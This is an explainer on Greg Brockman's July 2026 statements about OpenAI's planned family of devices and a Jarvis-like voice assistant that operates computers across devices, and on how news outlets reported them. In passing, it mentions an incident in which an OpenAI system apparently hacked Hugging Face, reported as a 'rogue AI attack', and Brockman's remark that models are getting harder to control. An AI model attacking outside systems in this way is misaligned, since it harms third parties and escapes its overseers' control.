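# Greg Brockman's July 2026 statements on OpenAI's device family and a Jarvis-like assistant

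## What had OpenAI built and announced before Brockman spoke?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In late July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, spoke publicly about plans for a "family of devices", meaning several pieces of hardware that OpenAI designs together, and for a voice assistant that would operate a person's computer and be present on all their devices. The assistant invited comparison with Jarvis, the talking assistant in the Iron Man films. OpenAI had been working on hardware with the designer Jony Ive since 2023, and by July 2026 its software could already carry out tasks on a desktop computer by clicking and typing.

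### Greg Brockman and the job of president

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, started university at Harvard, moved to MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join the payments start-up Stripe, where he became the first chief technology officer. In 2015 he founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. According to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), Brockman more or less ran the lab in its early years, while Altman still headed the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Altman became chief executive in 2019 and has been the company's public face since.

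Brockman has done quite different jobs as OpenAI's president. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Brockman lost his seat on it. Both men returned to the company within days, and Brockman later took a sabbatical from August to November 2024. He came back to a new group called Scaling, which manages the computing power that trains and runs OpenAI's models. By late 2025, Goldman writes, he was leading a data-centre programme to which OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion, so his job then was infrastructure rather than consumer devices.

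Brockman's job changed again in April 2026, when he stepped in for Fidji Simo, the executive who ran OpenAI's products, after she went on medical leave. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, the arrangement became permanent, with ChatGPT, the Codex agent and the developer interface in one organisation under him. On 9 July Simo announced a move to a part-time advisory role, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Unnamed sources then told CNBC that Brockman was the "new second-in-command" and, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), that OpenAI would not hire a successor to Simo. Bloomberg, citing an internal memo, reported that Simo's duties would go to Brockman, the finance chief Sarah Friar and the strategy chief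 Jason Kwon. The two accounts are compatible if Brockman took over the products and the others took over some of the business side.

However, *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information updated on 16 July, shows Brockman reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. The description of him coding is hard to reconcile with the rest of that summer's coverage and with his own account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* from September 2026. He said there that he had stayed close to the code for almost a decade after becoming Stripe's technology chief, and had since learned to move a team forward without being "hands on keyboard". The chart's description may be out of date.

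At a July roundtable with reporters, Brockman said he had focused the year before on computing power and getting models built, but was now focused on the "compute-powered economy", which seems to mean what people and businesses do with that computing power. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports the remark and cites a source who described him as "a founder in founder mode", meeting more customers and teams than ever before.

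Brockman was setting OpenAI's product strategy in July 2026, so his statements about products that month are good evidence of what the company intended, but weaker evidence of what the public will want. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its launch, and that its success surprised him because he had expected the stronger model due a few months later to be the one that took off.

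### ChatGPT, agents, Codex and the API

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Users type or speak a request, and a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text, generates a reply. Brockman put its number of users at about a billion in September 2026. The original version could only answer requests, so someone who asked how to reconcile two spreadsheets got instructions and had to do the work themselves.

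An agent also does the reconciling. It is an AI system that takes a goal, breaks it into steps, and carries them out with whatever software it has access to, checking each result before taking the next step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the company's announcement of 9 July, introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work. In one of its examples, the agent responds to a single request by turning customer research into a campaign brief, using the brief to create marketing material, and adapting that material for different markets. Such a job can run for hours. The user can watch, change direction, and decide which actions need approval first.

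The underlying technology comes from Codex, which OpenAI first built as an agent for programmers. Programming suits agents because a computer can run the code and show at once whether it works. Codex then spread beyond programmers. In July 2026, OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users, over a million of whom used it for work other than software development. In April, the Codex desktop app gained the ability to carry out tasks in the background on a person's computer, according to Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026). OpenAI said this would not interfere with whatever the person was doing. On 9 July, OpenAI merged that app into the ChatGPT desktop app, which gave anyone with the new app, including people on the free plan, the chatbot and the agent in one place.

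An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another without a human at the screen. OpenAI's API lets outside developers put its models into their products. The developer's software sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer. The API became OpenAI's first commercial product in 2020. A former engineer told Goldman that Brockman had "basically hacked together" the first version in a weekend, probably over Christmas.

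The limits of APIs also explain why it matters that an agent can operate a computer. For an agent to book a ticket or file an expense claim through an API, the booking or accounting software has to have one, and somebody has to write a connector between the two. Plenty of software has no API, or has one that covers only part of what a human user can do. An agent that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard needs no connector because it uses the same interface as a person. Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, he and his colleagues were already thinking that an AI trained on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse could in principle help with any task people do on a computer. His interest in an assistant that operates the computer is therefore about as old as the company and did not come from the hardware project.

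### From the first talks with Jony Ive to the purchase of io

That project began with Altman and Ive. Ive spent nearly three decades at Apple, where he played a leading role in designing the iMac, the iPhone and the Apple Watch, and left in 2019 to found a design studio, LoveFrom. In September 2023 The Information reported that he and Altman had met to discuss an AI device. *Blockbuster report of OpenAI’s talks with iPhone designer Jony Ive* (Confino, 2023) relayed the story in Fortune. The story relied on two people familiar with the conversations and gave hardly any details, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

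Altman and Ive (2025) confirmed the story in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, dated 21 May 2025. They wrote that LoveFrom and OpenAI had "quietly" begun working together two years earlier, and that their ambitions had come to need a separate company. Ive had therefore founded io in 2024 with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. The letter announced that io's team would now merge with OpenAI.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Buy Apple Alum Jony Ive’s AI Firm for $6.5 Billion* (2025) gave the price as nearly $6.5 billion, all of it in shares, and called the purchase the largest in OpenAI's history. A CNBC report on the site of NBC DFW had about $6.4 billion. Both are valuations of the whole of io, and OpenAI already owned part of it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive’s io Products in $6.5B all-stock deal* (2025), it held 23% from an earlier investment and paid $5 billion in shares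 for the other 77%. (Five billion divided by 0.77 comes to about 6.5 billion, so the figures agree.)

The deal brought OpenAI a small team with no product on sale. Fortune (2025) reported about 55 engineers and designers, who joined a staff of roughly 5,000. That works out to about $90 million in shares per person, though OpenAI was also buying designs, prototypes and Ive's time. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive’s AI Hardware Startup in $6.5 Billion Deal* named Tan and Hankey, both former Apple executives, as leaders of the team alongside Ive. Tan later became head of OpenAI's hardware team.

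Ive stayed outside OpenAI, and LoveFrom remained an independent firm. It took on design for all of OpenAI, including software, so his remit covers the look and feel of ChatGPT as well as any device. The merger with io's team was complete by 9 July 2025, when Altman and Ive added a note to their letter.

### What Altman and Ive promised in 2025

The phrase "family of devices" dates from the day of the purchase, fourteen months before Brockman used it. In a nine-minute video OpenAI released with the announcement, Altman described io's mission as creating "a family of devices that will let people use AI" to make things. *Life after Apple* (Combs, 2025) quotes this sentence and Altman's claim that a prototype Ive had given him was the coolest piece of technology the world would ever see.

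Altman said more to OpenAI's staff in a meeting that same day, and the Wall Street Journal obtained a recording. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Jony Ive are building a new AI device* (2025) summarises the Journal's account, in which the product would be a "third core device" that a person owns in addition to a laptop and a phone. It would be neither a phone nor a pair of smart glasses. MacTrast quotes the Journal's fuller description of an unobtrusive object that sits in a pocket or on a desk and is fully aware of its user's surroundings and life. Altman and Ive hoped it would help wean people off screens. Ive was also sceptical about making a wearable device, according to AppleInsider.

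In one meeting, Altman promised both a single "third core device" and a "family" of devices, though AppleInsider noted that he spoke mostly of one device. He most likely meant that one product would come first and others would follow. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship* that Ive had as many as 20 device ideas at the time of OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025.

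Altman also explained the purchase at the staff meeting. Under the original plan, io would have built and sold its own device running on OpenAI's technology. Altman told employees that this stopped making sense once he and Ive saw the device as central to using OpenAI rather than as an accessory. The two had liked the idea of mailing new computers to ChatGPT subscribers. Altman wanted to release the first device by late 2026 and to sell 100 million devices faster than any company had ever sold 100 million of something new. He said this could perhaps add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value. These figures were meant to rally employees on the day of a big acquisition, and nobody outside the company could check them against a product.

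In November 2025 Altman and Ive appeared on stage in San Francisco with Laurene Powell Jobs, the founder of the investment and philanthropy firm Emerson Collective. Altman spoke of "the first prototypes", although in May he had already praised a prototype as the coolest piece of technology in the world. Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025) probably explains the discrepancy. Altman said an earlier version had excited the team but had not made him want to pick it up and take a bite out of it, which was Ive's test of whether the design was right. If that was the prototype from the May video, the team had started redesigning it within six months.

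Altman and Ive described how the new version should feel to use, but not its shape. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*, reports that Altman compared using present-day devices to walking through Times Square, with lights flashing in one's face and small indignities along the way, and using the new one to sitting in a cabin by a lake. Ive spoke of a simplicity that comes close to looking naive, and of tools that people use "almost without thought".

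A phone interrupts because each app sends its own notifications, and nothing on the phone has enough information to judge which of them matter to the owner at that moment. Altman's device, at least in outline, would be calmer because it would collect that information and use it to decide what to filter out and when to ask the owner for a decision. To interrupt less, it would have to record more. Altman was open about this, telling Powell Jobs that the design work had started from the question of what it means for a device to know "everything you've ever thought about, read, said".

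## What did Brockman say about a "family of devices"?

Eight months after the conversation with Powell Jobs, Brockman told the journalist Joanna Stern that OpenAI was "building a family of devices". He would not say what any of them was, and he gave no date beyond saying that people should expect them soon. Altman had said much of this in 2025, but several news outlets treated the interview as if Brockman had announced particular products.

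### The interview with Joanna Stern

Stern wrote columns and made videos at the Wall Street Journal for 12 years before she founded her own media company, New Things. She is also the chief technology analyst at NBC News and the author of *I Am Not a Robot*, a book about spending a year using AI for almost everything. In May 2026, an interviewer at The Verge introduced her as someone who thinks wearable AI might lead to a killer app, a use good enough to justify the trade-offs of developing AI so fast, according to AI Nexus Daily's repost of the conversation, *Joanna Stern is not a robot, but she lived with them* (2026).

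She published the Brockman interview on her YouTube channel under the title "OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers". It was online by 29 July 2026, the date of The Verge's *OpenAI president says it’s ‘building a family of devices’* (2026). (Stern helped start The Verge, and its report calls her "our friend".)

Video Highlight's *OpenAI President On Reinventing Computers* lists the video's chapters with their times. Stern first asked why ChatGPT's spoken mode sounds so human, and about the soundproof masks that some office workers wear to talk to a computer without disturbing colleagues. A demonstration of ChatGPT Voice on a desktop computer followed. The passage on devices runs from about 6:30 to 8:08. Stern then moved on to Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, the redesigned ChatGPT desktop app, a possible stock-market listing, an incident in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging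 Face, the public backlash against AI, and the privacy of ChatGPT's temporary chats.

The discussion of devices took up a little over a minute and a half of a video that lasts more than 21 minutes. The app redesign took three times as long. Brockman said only a few sentences about hardware, and every article about the "family of devices" that week is based on them.

The comparison with Jarvis comes from a different occasion, a press briefing in New York on 23 July, which Forlini (2026) covered for Fortune in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*.

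### Stern's questions about the devices

When Stern asked whether OpenAI was making a smart speaker, Brockman replied, "We're building a family of devices", according to The News International's *OpenAI confirms to launch ChatGPT devices* (2026). His reply neither confirmed nor ruled out a speaker. Bloomberg had reported earlier in July that OpenAI was working on a speaker with no screen, a story that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also covered for Fortune in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*. Stevie Bonifield writes in the Verge report that Brockman also did not confirm an older rumour that the device might be a wearable like the Humane AI Pin, a now-discontinued small computer that clipped onto clothing.

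Brockman's refusal to deny the speaker is weak evidence that it exists. Companies with unreleased products usually decline to discuss any rumour, because denying the false ones would reveal which are true.

Stern also asked whether the device needs a screen, and Brockman answered, "we'll just have to see." T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show* quotes this reply and compares the device to Amazon's smart speaker with a built-in display. The T3 writer, Chris Hall, called the comparison a best guess. He reported that Brockman stressed the devices would not be limited to voice, which suggested to him something more than a microphone and a speaker. The Ukrainian technology site Gagadget covered the same interview and guessed the opposite, that OpenAI was designing around voice and might not need a screen at all. Brockman's words are consistent with both guesses.

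The reports differ more on why OpenAI wants several devices. According to The News International, Brockman emphasised that the company cared about adding value rather than about the launch itself. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Not just one*, an Android Authority article, that Brockman described the aim as highly useful products that people would be glad to live with. These could easily be two paraphrases of one remark. Neither article explains why usefulness calls for more than one product, but T3 offers an explanation involving OpenAI's chips.

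The last device question was about timing, and the reports quote Brockman's answer slightly differently. Bonifield has "you can expect them soon", T3 and The News International both have "you should expect them soon", and Gangwar quotes only "coming soon". "Should" is probably correct. Hall, in T3, says where in the video the device discussion starts and quotes the reply about the screen, which Bonifield leaves out, so he seems to have worked closely from the recording. The News International is less reliable, because it garbles a sentence about the lawsuit so that Ive, rather than Apple, appears to be suing OpenAI.

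The difference in wording hardly changes the meaning. In both versions, Brockman gave no month or year and did not say whether "soon" referred to unveiling the devices or selling them, which can happen many months apart in consumer electronics.

Brockman confirmed that OpenAI is developing more than one device. He declined to say whether one is a speaker or what form any of them takes. He was vague about the screen and the date, which he gave only as "soon".

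When Stern asked about Apple's lawsuit, he said: "We have no interest in other companies' trade secrets. We are plenty innovative."

### Did he connect the devices to OpenAI's own chips?

According to T3, Brockman said that OpenAI wants to deliver its experience across a range of devices because that is how it gets value out of the chips it is developing. T3 paraphrases him without quoting him, and no other report of the interview mentions chips.

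Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI has announced, is meant for data centres, although a reader could easily take the remark to mean that OpenAI is designing a chip to go inside the devices. OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the semiconductor company Broadcom for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. OpenAI describes it as the first step in a computing platform that the company plans to start deploying by the end of 2026. The tests that OpenAI published in August measured, among other things, the chip's output per kilowatt of electricity, using a model with about 120 billion parameters. Data-centre equipment is judged this way, and a model of that size would not fit in a small household gadget. Hall himself notes that Jalapeño is aimed at data centres and that OpenAI has yet to reveal the hardware for personal devices.

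The two are more plausibly connected by where the assistant would run. A small device with a voice assistant would most likely record what its owner says and send it to a data centre, where a chip such as Jalapeño would run the model and send back the reply. Each device sold would then bring more work for OpenAI's chips, and a company that has paid to design a chip wants to use it as much as possible. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, made a similar argument in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, four weeks after the interview. She described chips, data centres, models, products and "AI-native devices" as one system, in which better products increase demand and usage, which help the company improve everything else.

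Brockman may have been giving Stern a short version of that argument, which would explain T3's paraphrase without a secret chip. But the argument would be a reason to sell many devices rather than many kinds of device, so it only partly explains the "family". The remark is very weak evidence about what is inside the products.

### What was new

Altman had already used the phrase "family of devices" in May 2025, in the video about the purchase of io. Fortune (2025) reported that Ive told him on stage that October, "We're designing a family of products". Altman used the phrase again on 18 December 2025 in a video interview with Alex Kantrowitz of the technology publication Big Technology. When Kantrowitz asked about a rumour that the device would be the size of a phone and have no screen, Altman corrected him, saying OpenAI would release a "small family of devices", according to The Star's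 *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI’s upcoming devices* (2025).

Stern's exchange with Brockman went much the same way seven months later. She asked about one rumoured product, and he answered with the plural.

Brockman said less about screens than Altman had. Altman would not tell Kantrowitz whether the devices would have one, but he did say that a screen would confine the device to "the same way we've had graphical user interfaces working for many decades", meaning the windows, icons and menus of an ordinary computer, and that a keyboard would slow people down. Altman and Ive had also told employees that they did not want a device with a screen, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Brockman's "we'll just have to see" could mean that OpenAI had changed its mind, or that one member of the family has a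 screen and another does not. It could also mean that he did not want to reveal a product detail before the launch, which would not require any change of plan.

The clearest change was in timing. Brockman's "soon" is more encouraging than either of two statements Altman made in 2025. In one, Altman warned, "Do not expect anything very soon". Windows Central quotes this alongside a report that problems with privacy, computing power and the assistant's personality had delayed the device beyond 2026. In the other, which Fortune reported in November 2025, he said OpenAI would release the device in less than two years, which allowed for any date up to late 2027.

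Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had already sounded more encouraging in January 2026, when he listed devices among the company's big attractions for the year and promised news "much later in the year", according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Brockman added almost nothing to what Lehane had said about the date.

Brockman indicated that OpenAI was keeping to its plan despite Apple's lawsuit over the same hardware effort, which was already under way when Stern interviewed him. He repeated that there would be several devices and that they were coming soon, when he could have said they would take longer than OpenAI had hoped or refused to discuss hardware because of the case. But an executive whose company is being sued has every reason to sound untroubled, so his confidence is not evidence that the lawsuit won't affect the schedule.

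### How the headlines went further

Bonifield's headline for The Verge quoted Brockman's words about "building a family of devices" and added only that they are for OpenAI's chatbots. Other headlines went further, including Agarwal's (2026) for Digital Trends, *OpenAI president confirms a family of ChatGPT devices is coming soon*, which combined two separate answers and made the whole family seem to be on its way. The article's summary is more careful and describes Brockman as staying quiet on release dates and specifications.

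Agarwal's headline fits Brockman's use of "them", but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI will release first. In February, MacRumors reported that a smart lamp and smart glasses would not be ready before 2028, that every device except the speaker was at an early stage, and that OpenAI might cancel some of them. If that was still true in July, "soon" can only have applied to the first device, or perhaps the first two.

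Other writers treated the speaker as settled fact. The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026) accurately reports that Brockman "neither denied nor detailed" the speaker. But it also presents the speaker as probably the first of a range, and later states that OpenAI is "not only making a speaker" but reportedly a phone as well. It ends by saying that OpenAI has confirmed "the what and the why", although Brockman had refused to tell Stern what the devices were. The speaker may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from Bloomberg and The Information, and a reader of The Next Web could easily think it came from Brockman.

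Gagadget made the strongest claim about the purpose of the devices. According to its headline, the hardware will make people forget the keyboard, and according to its summary, OpenAI plans to abandon keyboards in favour of voice. But Brockman predicted that people would talk to their computers for the "vast majority" of what they do, which leaves some typing, and he was talking about computers in general. Gagadget also illustrated the story with pictures of an imaginary device, generated by the rival chatbot Grok. It says so in the captions, but someone who saw only the pictures might mistake them for a leak.

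The 2026 date entered the coverage gradually. Gangwar reported that Brockman had given no release timeline, then ended his article with Lehane's statement that the first device was "on track" for an unveiling in the second half of 2026. He attributed the statement correctly but introduced it by writing that earlier reports had suggested "a similar timeline", as if Brockman's "soon" were a timeline.

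The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал based its story on Gangwar's. The body of *OpenAI створює лінійку гаджетів для ChatGPT* (2026) still cites Lehane as the source and describes the 2026 event as a presentation of the first device. The short description written for search engines omits both points and states that the first gadgets will appear in 2026 and become part of everyday life. Most readers would take this to mean that they could buy one that year, but when Axios spoke to Lehane in January, he did not commit to a device going on sale in 2026.

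T3 covered the same material better. Hall wrote that "soon" could mean an announcement in 2026, and in the same sentence reminded readers of earlier information that shipping would not start until February 2027.

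## What is the Jarvis-like assistant Brockman described?

The voice assistant Brockman described would run a person's computer and follow them across devices, including glasses and wearables from other companies. He described it to journalists in New York on 23 July 2026, a few days before the Stern interview came out. OpenAI released part of it the same day, but work on other parts had barely begun.

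### The July 23 briefing

OpenAI held the briefing as a private media roundtable, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*. Fortune and the technology site CNET both reported what Brockman said there. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives a detailed account of CNET's story in *OpenAI将打造“贾维斯”式语音助手* (2026) and reports a demonstration of ChatGPT Live, another name for the new ChatGPT Voice, which can listen while it speaks and handle interruptions.

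That day OpenAI also brought ChatGPT Voice to the desktop app. Impress Watch's *新「ChatGPT Voice」がデスクトップ対応* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI said users could "control your computer and direct multiple agents" by voice alone. In OpenAI's example, a user preparing for a work trip asks ChatGPT to check the calendar for conflicts, search the inbox for flight changes and prepare meeting notes, then makes coffee while agents do this in the background. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* that the company called the launch "a step toward this future".

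Much of the press interest that day was in the hacking of Hugging Face. Brockman dodged questions about it, according to Fortune (2026), and said the company was still investigating. He suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) opens with that remark. Fortune ran that story the next morning but did not publish his remarks on voice until 4 August. In the meantime, readers in several countries learned about the assistant from retellings of CNET's story.

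### Who brought up Jarvis?

In the Iron Man films, the inventor Tony Stark talks to Jarvis as he would to a colleague, and Jarvis runs his house, workshop and much of his armoured suit. Household voice assistants already answer questions and set timers, so the main difference in a Jarvis-like assistant would be the ability to do substantial work.

The reports disagree about who compared the assistant to Jarvis. According to IT之家, OpenAI used the demonstration to introduce a larger goal, a voice assistant like Jarvis, and Brockman then said the company was preparing to move in that direction. IT之家 uses the name in its narration but not in any quotation from Brockman. Jin's article for the Russian site iXBT, *Создатели ChatGPT готовят ответ Джарвису из «Железного человека»* (2026), attributes the goal to Brockman, but only in paraphrase. The Turkish newspaper Sabah attributes it to the company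 in *OpenAI’dan giyilebilir teknoloji hamlesi* (2026). Forlini, who quotes Brockman in English from the same roundtable, does not mention Jarvis.

The name "Jarvis" could have come from CNET's reporter, from whoever gave the demonstration, or from Brockman in an unquoted remark. IT之家's order of events makes it slightly more likely that someone else supplied the name and Brockman agreed with the idea. Jin cites CNET and the Indian Express, and could easily have merged those two steps. Either way, "Jarvis-like" is a fair label for the general goal, but it doesn't show that OpenAI plans to reproduce the film character's specific abilities.

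IT之家 quotes Brockman's English remarks in Chinese translation, so their exact wording is lost. Forlini has the original English for one of them, his remark that clicking and typing will turn out to have been a "phase" that people never really wanted, and it means the same in both. This gives some reassurance that the other quotations, most of which concern the assistant, are also translated accurately.

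### What the assistant would do

Brockman argued that speech brings the computer "closer to you rather than you having to contort yourself around the machine". When OpenAI released the GPT-Live voice models on 8 July, before the briefing, it already saw them as a step towards voice becoming the main way people interact with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

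The assistant would also need to act on what it hears, and Brockman pointed to Codex for this. According to IT之家, he said that ChatGPT Live was tied to the Codex app for now, but that it did not have to be and that keeping the two together made little sense. He added that Codex could already operate an entire computer and would become much more capable.

This remark makes sense once the reader knows that Codex does the clicking and typing. ChatGPT Live takes the spoken instruction, and Codex carries it out. InternetUA's *OpenAI хоче інтегрувати ChatGPT в розумні окуляри сторонніх розробників* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling, describes Codex as a tool for writing code, which makes the remark hard to follow. If people could use the voice part without opening the Codex app, they could give the instruction from a phone or a pair of glasses and have a computer elsewhere do the job. OpenAI already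 offered a limited version of this in July. Impress Watch reports that iPhone users could connect remotely to work in Codex and direct it through ChatGPT Voice.

Brockman also said that the voice assistant should be a single interface present on all devices. The Shift AI's *OpenAI More Interested In Devices Now* quotes two words of his original English, "the interface". He did not explain what would make it the same assistant everywhere. Presumably it would need to keep its user's history, accounts and unfinished tasks from one device to the next.

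### ChatGPT on other companies' glasses

OpenAI cannot make every device its assistant would run on, and Brockman said the company was "very interested" in bringing ChatGPT to wearables through future APIs. In IT之家's fuller account, he called connections to other devices and services an important use of the API and said anyone could connect once it was open. But he said the APIs OpenAI might use for this were at a very early stage.

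InternetUA notes that some smart glasses already use OpenAI's models indirectly, but that this works less well than a direct connection would. Brockman must therefore have meant something more, perhaps letting glasses connect to the wearer's own ChatGPT, with its memory and agents. Today a manufacturer can only send a question to a model and play back the answer. None of the accounts describes the technical design.

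An assistant on glasses would also need different permissions from a desktop app. One meant to help with whatever its user is looking at needs the camera, and InternetUA writes that Brockman stressed this approach as essential to OpenAI. IT之家 does not include this remark. InternetUA took its text from another site that was retelling CNET, so the attribution to Brockman is shaky, although the technical point is sound. Sabah adds that wearables need software that can run constantly in the background. The company that makes the glasses or their operating system decides whether an outside assistant can use the camera or run in the background.

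Google has an advantage here because it makes both the assistant and the operating system. InternetUA reports that Google was preparing to build its Gemini assistant into Android XR, its system for smart glasses, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no direct integration with such devices.

Sabah overstates what Brockman said about smart glasses. Its headline says ChatGPT is "coming to smart glasses", and its summary says he announced new APIs under development for this. He named no manufacturer or date, and by his own account the work had hardly started.

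### The "neglected problem"

Brockman also spoke briefly about OpenAI's own hardware. According to IT之家, he said the company was working on a solution to a problem that it cared about a great deal and that others had long neglected. He thought the solution represented where AI as a whole was going, and that OpenAI had a distinctive angle that other products might not cover. IT之家 takes this to mean that the hardware may take a different approach from existing wearables.

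This remark reveals almost nothing, because Brockman did not name the problem or the people who have it, and nearly every company with an unreleased product believes it has noticed something its competitors missed. The problem could be the constant interruptions that Altman complained about in November 2025. It could equally be the contortions around a screen and keyboard that Brockman mentioned at the same briefing. A speaker, a pendant or a pen could be presented as a solution to either. The remark does suggest that OpenAI did not see its device as a slightly better version of an existing product, but Altman and Ive had been saying that for over a year.

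### From "superapp" to a single system

Most of what people called Jarvis in July 2026 was already in an internal strategy document that surfaced in the antitrust case against Google. The document set out a plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that "deeply understands you" and becomes "your interface to the internet". Open's *Transforming ChatGPT* reports that the assistant would manage calendars, answer questions and take on harder work such as coding.

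In April 2026 OpenAI was calling its plan a "superapp", meaning one application that replaces several. Kantrowitz interviewed Brockman that month for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). Kantrowitz described the superapp as a combination of business and coding uses, and asked why OpenAI had shut down video generation and moved towards business when it seemed to be winning with consumers. They also discussed the personal assistant, so the business software and the consumer assistant were already part of one plan.

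OpenAI updated Codex the same month, and Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* describes two features that an assistant would need besides control of the computer. Codex could recall the context of earlier tasks and use it to suggest work its user had not asked for. At the start of the day, for example, it might propose replying to a colleague's comment on a draft. OpenAI offered the memory features only as a preview.

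By the end of July, Brockman no longer liked the word "superapp", even though OpenAI had just merged Codex into ChatGPT. According to the edited Chinese transcript in 智东西's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026), he told Stern that the company was building something much larger. He said it included a new way of interacting with the desktop and was moving from the user's own computer to the cloud. The editors summarise the goal as an "AI operating system", which may be their phrase rather than his.

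The existing product was far from a Jarvis-like assistant. Brockman admitted that the merged desktop app was "kind of a mess", as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’* reported, and he described it as a transitional stage toward an app without tabs. The separate Work tab might become part of ChatGPT by the end of 2026. Users would then no longer have to decide whether to send a request to the chatbot or the agent.

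He also told Stern that agents would one day report to the user when the user wakes up and ask for approval. This goes further than the work-trip example from the briefing, where the user starts every task. Here the agents would already have found things to do, much as Codex had begun suggesting tasks in April.

A few days later Brockman described a difficulty with assistants that act for people. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes him on 1 August saying that many OpenAI employees had connected their ChatGPT to Slack, the workplace messaging service. Their colleagues "really don't like" it when someone else's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked. Brockman concluded that people want AI to give them time back or improve their time together, not to separate them. The example comes from one company, but its staff are probably more tolerant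 of AI than most, so the reaction elsewhere could well be worse. The difficulty affects tasks that usually involve other people, such as arranging a meeting, more than tasks like checking a calendar.

In September Brockman talked mainly about the AI's ability to operate a computer. OpenAI was about to release its Astra model, and he told Stratechery that this ability had become practical. *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he called it something close to a universal connector. He added that companies would still need guardrails and ways to supervise and trace what the AI did.

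He also gave a commercial reason for moving beyond chat. A person who uses ChatGPT in place of a search engine may not notice when the model gets smarter. An assistant that completes long tasks would make the improvement obvious, which matters to a company that spends so much on better models. He said OpenAI wanted consumers and businesses to share one system.

The core of the plan hardly changed between April and September. OpenAI would build one assistant, using the same technology for home and work, that operates software for its user. Brockman's emphasis followed OpenAI's releases. He talked about voice on the day ChatGPT Voice reached the desktop and about computer use just before Astra's release, so the shift between those topics is weak evidence of a change in strategy. Dropping the "superapp" label looks more substantial, because a person opens an app on a particular machine, and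 by July he was describing an assistant that would be on all of a person's machines.

### Can OpenAI sell devices and also be on everyone else's?

An assistant that works on every manufacturer's hardware gives people less reason to buy OpenAI's. Altman and Ive wanted their device to be central to using OpenAI, but it would be less central if any pair of glasses could do the same job.

OpenAI still has good reasons to do both. ChatGPT's users already own phones and computers and will buy other companies' wearables whatever OpenAI does. If Gemini is built into their glasses and ChatGPT is awkward to reach, some of them will get used to Gemini. Supplying ChatGPT to other manufacturers would also bring OpenAI more usage without the cost of making and selling the hardware, which fits Friar's argument about demand. Amazon has long done both with Alexa, selling its own Echo speakers while letting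 other companies build the assistant into theirs.

The other manufacturers may be less keen, because a glasses maker would be giving a prominent place on its product to a firm that plans to compete with it. Google also has little reason to give ChatGPT the same access to Android XR as Gemini has.

Brockman did not say how much of the assistant OpenAI would offer through the API, and with the API at such an early stage, OpenAI may not have decided. If it offered everything, its own devices would have to compete on design or by solving the neglected problem he left unnamed. If it kept the best features for itself, the assistant would be worse on other companies' hardware, and "the interface" on all devices would be several interfaces of different quality.

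The two plans may conflict least over glasses. In remarks reported in September, Altman said he found it "very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light" (Tom's Guide, *I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera*). Olivier (2026), in *Le patron d'OpenAI n'aime pas les lunettes connectées*, concluded that OpenAI was much less interested in smart glasses than Meta, Samsung, Google or Amazon. If so, OpenAI would lose few device sales by supplying an assistant for those companies' glasses, though ChatGPT would then receive images from the kind of camera that makes Altman uncomfortable.

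## How does the assistant work now, and what does it still lack?

The assistant OpenAI offered when Brockman spoke consists of two AI systems. A voice model holds the conversation, and a stronger model or an agent carries out the tasks. Since then, OpenAI has improved both and added agents that look for useful things to do without being asked. It has published much less about how often the assistant completes long tasks correctly.

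### Why the older voice modes interrupted people

The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the results slow and stilted. The process also lost information because a transcript leaves out tone and pacing, so a hesitant "yes" looks the same as a firm one.

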